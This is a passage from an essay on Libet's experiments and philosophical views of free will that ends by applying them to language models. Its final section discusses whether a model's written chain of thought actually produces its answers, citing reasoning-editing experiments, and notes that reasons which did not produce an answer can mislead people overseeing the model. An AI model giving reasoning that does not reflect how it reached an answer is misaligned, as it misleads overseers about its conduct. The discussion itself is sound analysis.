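Libet's students had also planned to move when they agreed to the task, and Scientific American points out that this planning presumably influenced how each movement later began. But it gave them no reason to choose one moment over another, whereas a prompt often contains what the model needs to reach its answer. A model's early answer may therefore result from considering reasons, which the early drift in the students' brain activity cannot, at least with respect to when they moved.

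## What the findings show about free choice

The argument from Libet's experiment also needs its fourth premise, that a choice is free only if conscious or explicit deliberation produces it. Taken literally, this premise rules out too much, because people in conversation rarely choose each word before they say it, yet others hold them responsible for what they say. In *Is Free Will an Illusion?*, Nahmias calls fluent conversation a good example of free action, because speakers have usually thought about what sort of thing they want to say and monitor themselves as they talk. He finds a weaker requirement plausible, that a free action must come from reasons the person has consciously considered at some point or would accept if they considered them.

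Under the weaker requirement, deliberation can come hours or years before the act, so a recording of the last few seconds can't show that deliberation played no part. Philosophers also disagree about whether freedom requires anything more, and the findings have different implications for each view.

### Scientists who see a threat

John-Dylan Haynes, whose group predicted button presses from brain scans, said that "it seems that the brain is making the decision before the person", according to Scientific American. That wording treats a person's brain as a separate agent. Haynes put the worry better in a passage Nahmias quotes, where he asked how he could call a will his own if he did not know when it occurred or what it had decided. If people learn of their choices only afterwards, they seem to be observing those choices rather than making them.

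This worry depends on people learning of their decisions late, and Libet's instructions may have encouraged late reports. Nahmias describes a 2010 experiment by Pockett and Purdy in which participants reported either when they felt an urge to press one of two buttons or when they decided to press it. Many placed their decisions before both their urges and the usual start of Libet's drift. Such reports are no easier to check than Libet's, but they make it doubtful that his W times were when people decided.

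Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, argues from prediction instead. In *Your Brain as the Source of Free Will Worth Wanting*, Nahmias quotes Harris's thought experiment about a perfect brain scanner, whose operators would know what you were about to think and do just before you did. You would still feel free, but Harris thinks their knowledge would expose the feeling as an illusion. Patrick Haggard, who worked on several of the experiments with Libet's clock, rejects a different idea, free will "in the spiritual sense", because he thinks there is no ghost in the machine.

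Nahmias points out that these arguments share a form. Their proponents claim that free will requires something to be false, and that science is showing it to be true. Such an argument works only if both claims are about the same thing and both are correct. Most scientists would agree with Haggard that the brain contains no ghost, so the argument depends on whether free will requires one. In a representative US survey of almost 400 people, 29% agreed that people without non-physical souls would lack free will, and 41% disagreed. Nahmias admits that questions like this are a poor guide to how people use the concept, and most people in the same research said that humans do have such souls. Still, the result doesn't support the assumption that free will, as most people understand it, requires a non-physical soul.

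### Libertarians and earlier causes

According to Fischborn, those who argue from Libet-style experiments often attribute a libertarian view of free will to ordinary people and then claim that the experiments refute it. Libertarians in this sense, which is unrelated to politics, believe that people have free will and that they could not have it if determinism were true. Determinism is the thesis that a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails a complete description of it at every other time.

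In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets out the best-known argument for the libertarian view, Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, the state of the universe 100 million years ago fixed what people choose today. Nobody can alter that state, so nobody can alter today's choices, and nobody has free will. Libertarians accept this reasoning and conclude that determinism must be false, at least for free choices.

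A libertarian would have reason to worry if early brain activity left only one possible outcome. No experiment has found that, and the scans' 60% accuracy leaves open whether the choice was already settled. Nahmias argues that brain research could not establish determinism anyway, because a brain is not a closed system. Activity seven seconds before a button press can't guarantee the press, since the experimenter might tell the participant in the meantime not to press anything. He is right about brain activity, but a determinist could agree, because determinism is a claim about the state of the whole world, which includes the experimenter.

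The experiments also did not study the kind of choice in which Robert Kane, a prominent libertarian, locates free will. He locates it in self-forming actions, difficult decisions through which people shape who they become. Wittmann, Montemayor and Dorato (2025), in *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, note that a button press bears little resemblance to such a decision. Even the choices between charities in the donation experiment are very different from one. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), the philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that a person's life might happen to contain no self-forming actions. On Kane's view, that person would have no free will, despite seeming just like everyone else.

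The accumulator model, in which noise determines when a person moves, seems to offer little support for a libertarian view of free will. The noise may have definite causes. If it doesn't, the moment of the press is random, which does not seem to make the press more the person's own. Aaronson accepts that ordinary randomness can't supply freedom, but he argues that an event could be neither determined nor random in the usual sense if nobody could assign reliable probabilities to it even in principle. He thinks free will would require this kind of unpredictability and that nobody yet knows whether brains have it. Libet's experiment and its successors were not designed to test for it.

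### Responding to reasons, and control over time

Compatibilists hold that people could have free will even if determinism were true. Nahmias cites a survey of almost 1,000 philosophy faculty in which 59% were compatibilists, 14% were libertarians, and 12% thought there was no free will.

One influential version comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. *Responsibility and Control* (1998) requires that the process that actually leads to an action be the person's own and respond to reasons. A process responds to reasons if, in a suitable range of cases, a good enough reason to act differently would lead the person to do so. Someone who drives to work would take the train on hearing that the road had flooded, whereas someone with a severe compulsion to wash might carry on even if the water were scalding. Both actions have causes, and brain activity may precede awareness in both, but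 only the driver's process responds to reasons.

*Free Will and Neuroscience* also lists responsiveness to reasons as a condition of free will, alongside the ability to do otherwise and control over one's choices. Rolling a die to decide whom to marry is its example of a choice that fails this condition. Libet's students, who waited for an urge, similarly had no reason to prefer one moment to another. By this standard, the timing of their flicks was a poor example of a free choice, so finding an early cause for it does little to undermine free will.

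Dennett denies that there is a point in the brain where the decision to flick and the sight of the clock come together. Libet had to assume such a point so that the student could note that the two coincide. If Dennett is right, a decision takes time and doesn't happen at a single moment, and the early activity may be part of the person's deciding instead of something that happens to the person beforehand. On his account, the ability to foresee likely consequences and avoid bad ones is what matters for freedom. People can exercise that ability over days, and it requires causes to have reliable effects.

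Wittmann and colleagues develop a similar view from the Stoics. They distinguish a choice, which is an event, from free will, which they treat as a trait that people build through practice by learning which impulses to approve and which to reject. Suppose a man who tends to send angry replies trains himself over a year to leave them until morning. A recording of the seconds before one keypress would miss nearly all of the control he has gained. The paper assumes compatibilism, so it shows what compatibilists can say about Libet but gives libertarians no reason to change their view.

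Schleim (2026) writes in *Free will beyond confusion* that criminal law takes a similar approach. Courts ask what kind of causes an act had, since every act presumably has causes. German law, for example, excuses defendants whose disorder impairs their insight or control, and even a brain tumour is an excuse only if it has that effect. Schleim argues that responsibility would face a real problem if unconscious brain activity forced people to act in ways they could not consciously object to. For simple movements, the red-light experiment is evidence against this, since people could stop after the drift had begun.

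### Causes and bypassing

Nahmias thinks many arguments from neuroscience confuse two claims. One is that a choice has causes, including earlier brain activity. The other is that those causes bypass the person's deliberation, so that deliberating makes no difference to what the person does.

In his example, someone has until five o'clock to accept one of two jobs. She imagines each job, talks to friends, and accepts the more challenging one. Her upbringing and her brain's earlier activity may explain why she values a challenge. If she accepts the job because she values a challenge, her deliberation has causes and also has an effect. Her deliberation would be bypassed if she would have accepted the same job whatever she had thought that afternoon.

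The difference is easy to draw. Let $E$ be the early signal, $D$ the deliberation and $C$ the choice. The two possibilities are

$$E \rightarrow D \rightarrow C \qquad \text{and} \qquad D \leftarrow E \rightarrow C.$$

On the left, the early activity ($E$) leads to the choice ($C$) through the deliberation ($D$). On the right, the early activity produces the deliberation and the choice separately, and the deliberation has no effect on the choice. In both cases the early activity comes first and predicts the choice, possibly with the same accuracy. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to change $D$ while holding $E$ fixed and see whether $C$ changes.

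Only the diagram on the right would trouble most compatibilists, and determinism doesn't imply what it shows. In the 3:16 AM interview *questioning willusionism*, Nahmias contrasts determinism with the fate of Oedipus, who was going to sleep with his mother whatever he did to avoid it. If determinism is true, what happens tomorrow depends on what people do today.

Nahmias suspects that people who see determinism as a threat often have bypassing in mind, the idea that people's reasons have no effect on what they do. He and two colleagues tested this with a story about Jill, who wears a brain scanner for a month. It predicts every decision she makes, including her vote, with perfect accuracy and before she is aware of deciding. Across a range of questions, 75–90% of participants said that this did not conflict with free will or responsibility. The minority who disagreed also tended to say that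 people's reasons would then be bypassed.

The participants were college students, and some may have rejected, without saying so, the idea that a scanner could do this to a person making real decisions. The direction of the link is also uncertain, since people might deny that reasons matter in a determined world because they already think nobody there could really act. Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, acknowledge that earlier studies of what people mean by "free will" had conflicting results.

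Few of the brain experiments test for bypassing. Libet's experiments and the scanning studies recorded the early signal and the movement but did not change anything in between. The red-light experiment changed what people saw in between, but not what they were deliberating about. The best test comes from outside neuroscience. In the planning experiments that Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled, making a specific plan helped people do what they intended. This is good evidence against bypassing as a general account of human action, though it doesn't show how often deliberation matters outside such experiments.

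A critic could say that the brain activity underlying a conscious plan caused the action and that the plan itself had no effect. Nahmias replies that no brain experiment could establish this, because it is a philosophical claim about how minds relate to brains. He also thinks the same reasoning would imply that neurons have no effects, because the particles that compose them would cause everything. Yet a bird's wings help it fly even though the bird consists of quarks. An experiment could, however, show that the brain processes behind deliberation occur too late to affect the action, or that they are not among its causes.

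Some findings in social psychology suggest that deliberation matters less than people think. Whether someone helps a stranger can depend on the number of bystanders, the noise of the street, or whether the person is in a hurry. Few people would accept these as good reasons. Nahmias concludes that such findings show people are less free than they think, but not that they lack freedom altogether. That seems a fair reading, and it treats freedom as a matter of degree, which researchers could measure for different kinds of choice.

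### Scepticism that does not rest on Libet

Derk Pereboom denies that people have the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame or praise, but he does not base this on Libet's findings. In an overview of sceptical views, he treats the appeal to Libet and Wegner as a distinct route to scepticism and lists himself among the philosophers whose case does not depend on determinism. In *Living without Free Will*, he argues separately against libertarians, asking whether their view is coherent and whether the evidence supports the idea that an agent can start a chain of causes.

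Pereboom uses four thought experiments to argue against compatibilists. In each, a man called Plum commits a murder after weighing his reasons, and he meets all the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. In the first case, neuroscientists directly manipulate his brain so that he reasons selfishly. In the second, they designed him at the start of his life to reason that way. In the third, a strict upbringing made him that way, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case and sees no relevant difference between any case and the next. If he is right, Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either.

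Plum's deliberation works in all four of Pereboom's cases, and he would not have committed the murder if he had weighed his reasons differently. So Pereboom could accept that no Libet-style experiment has shown that decisions bypass deliberation and still deny that Plum deserves blame, because Plum's reasons came from sources beyond his control. Schleim raises a related problem for compatibilists with the example of someone who grew up in a community that taught contempt for other ethnic groups.

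Nahmias replies that the source of a choice is the factor whose changes would most reliably change the choice, and which would still lead to it if other circumstances varied. When a man like Plum is manipulated, that factor is the manipulators' intention, because they would adjust their methods to get the choice they wanted. In an ordinary determined world, nothing in the distant past controls the choice in this way, so the person's own reasons are a better candidate. This reply is convincing when the manipulators keep watching and adjusting. It is less convincing if a freak accident gave Plum the same brain, because many people would still hesitate to blame him even though no outside intention was involved.

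### What a prediction can settle

Aaronson thinks that better-than-chance prediction is "just too low a bar" to matter to free will, since people are already predictable enough for advertisers to rely on it. He would want to know whether a scanner can predict people's choices better than his grandmother could. He once wrote a program that predicted which of two keys people would press next, using only what they had pressed after similar sequences before. It was right about 70% of the time, compared with about 60% for the predictions Soon and colleagues made from brain scans.

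For Aaronson, accuracy and lead time both matter. Predicting choices with 51% accuracy would disturb nobody, but 99% might. A prediction made a minute ahead leaves time for a deliberate choice, while one made a tenth of a second ahead concerns little more than a reflex. Predictions from the scans come impressively early but are very inaccurate. The readiness potential gives only a short lead, and its accuracy is unknown without a count of the drifts that no movement follows.

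Compatibilists would add that a choice can be free even if it is perfectly predictable. Someone who knows a friend well may be certain that she won't steal his wallet, because he knows what she cares about, and her honesty is still her own. A scanner that detected her reasons as she considered them would predict her choice in much the same way.

How people interpret a prediction depends heavily on what they are told it means. Nahmias gave 152 people a report of an imaginary experiment in which scientists predicted which course students would choose from their brain activity as they weighed the options. When the headline and the scientist's comments called free will an illusion, 63% of readers thought the study was evidence against free will, compared with 16% when the headline and comments presented the study as showing how free will works. Both versions reported the same data, which included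 no test of whether weighing the options had affected the students' choices.

### Early answers and freedom in models

Being able to predict a language model's answer shows even less about whether the choice was free. Anyone with a copy of the model, the prompt and the random numbers used to pick its tokens can run the copy first and get the answer in advance. The prediction is perfect if the hardware behaves identically. This works equally well for questions whose answers a probe can read at once and for the Parity problems, where a probe could only guess until the model counted the last digit. If predictability ruled out freedom, none of the model's answers would be free, regardless of what probes found.

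The timing of a model's answers also makes no difference to whether it meets Aaronson's requirement for freedom. He requires a kind of unpredictability that goes beyond ordinary randomness, where an outsider can still calculate the probabilities. An outsider with access to the program can do this for a digital computer with a random-number generator, so a model running on one would lack freedom in his sense whether its answers settled early or late. A libertarian who required undetermined choices might ask whether the random numbers were truly random, which a probe on the activations can't show either.

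On Fischer and Ravizza's account, an early answer could still respond to reasons, such as the date and the object in an anachronistic sentence. But that isn't enough for freedom, since a thermostat also responds to relevant changes. Fischer and Ravizza also require the process to be the agent's own, which involves the agent coming to see itself as responsible for what the process does. Probes don't measure whether a model sees itself this way. Pereboom's argument would apply to the model either way, since a company trained it to respond as it does, much as the neuroscientists designed Plum in the second case.

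How early a model's decision can be decoded doesn't show whether the model has any freedom. A pocket calculator, for example, doesn't have the answer to a long sum until it has finished calculating, and nobody thinks that makes it free.

Early decodability does bear on whether the written reasons produced the answer. This is a question about bypassing, with the chain of thought as $D$, and researchers can test it more directly in models than in people by changing the reasoning while keeping the prompt the same. When Cox and colleagues did this, wrong reasoning overturned far more answers about anachronisms than about whether an action was appropriate. The early signal was equally readable on both tasks, so it could not have revealed this difference. Their edits show that written reasoning can influence an answer, but not how much the model's unedited reasoning contributed to its original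 answers.

People read a model's chain of thought to find out why it refused a request or called a tool. If the written reasons did not produce the answer, they can mislead those readers even when the answer is correct. Similarly, suppose a judge makes up her mind during a hearing and writes her opinion a week later. Her ruling may be sound and based on the evidence, but if the opinion leaves out what persuaded her, a lawyer who uses it to predict her next ruling may predict it wrongly.
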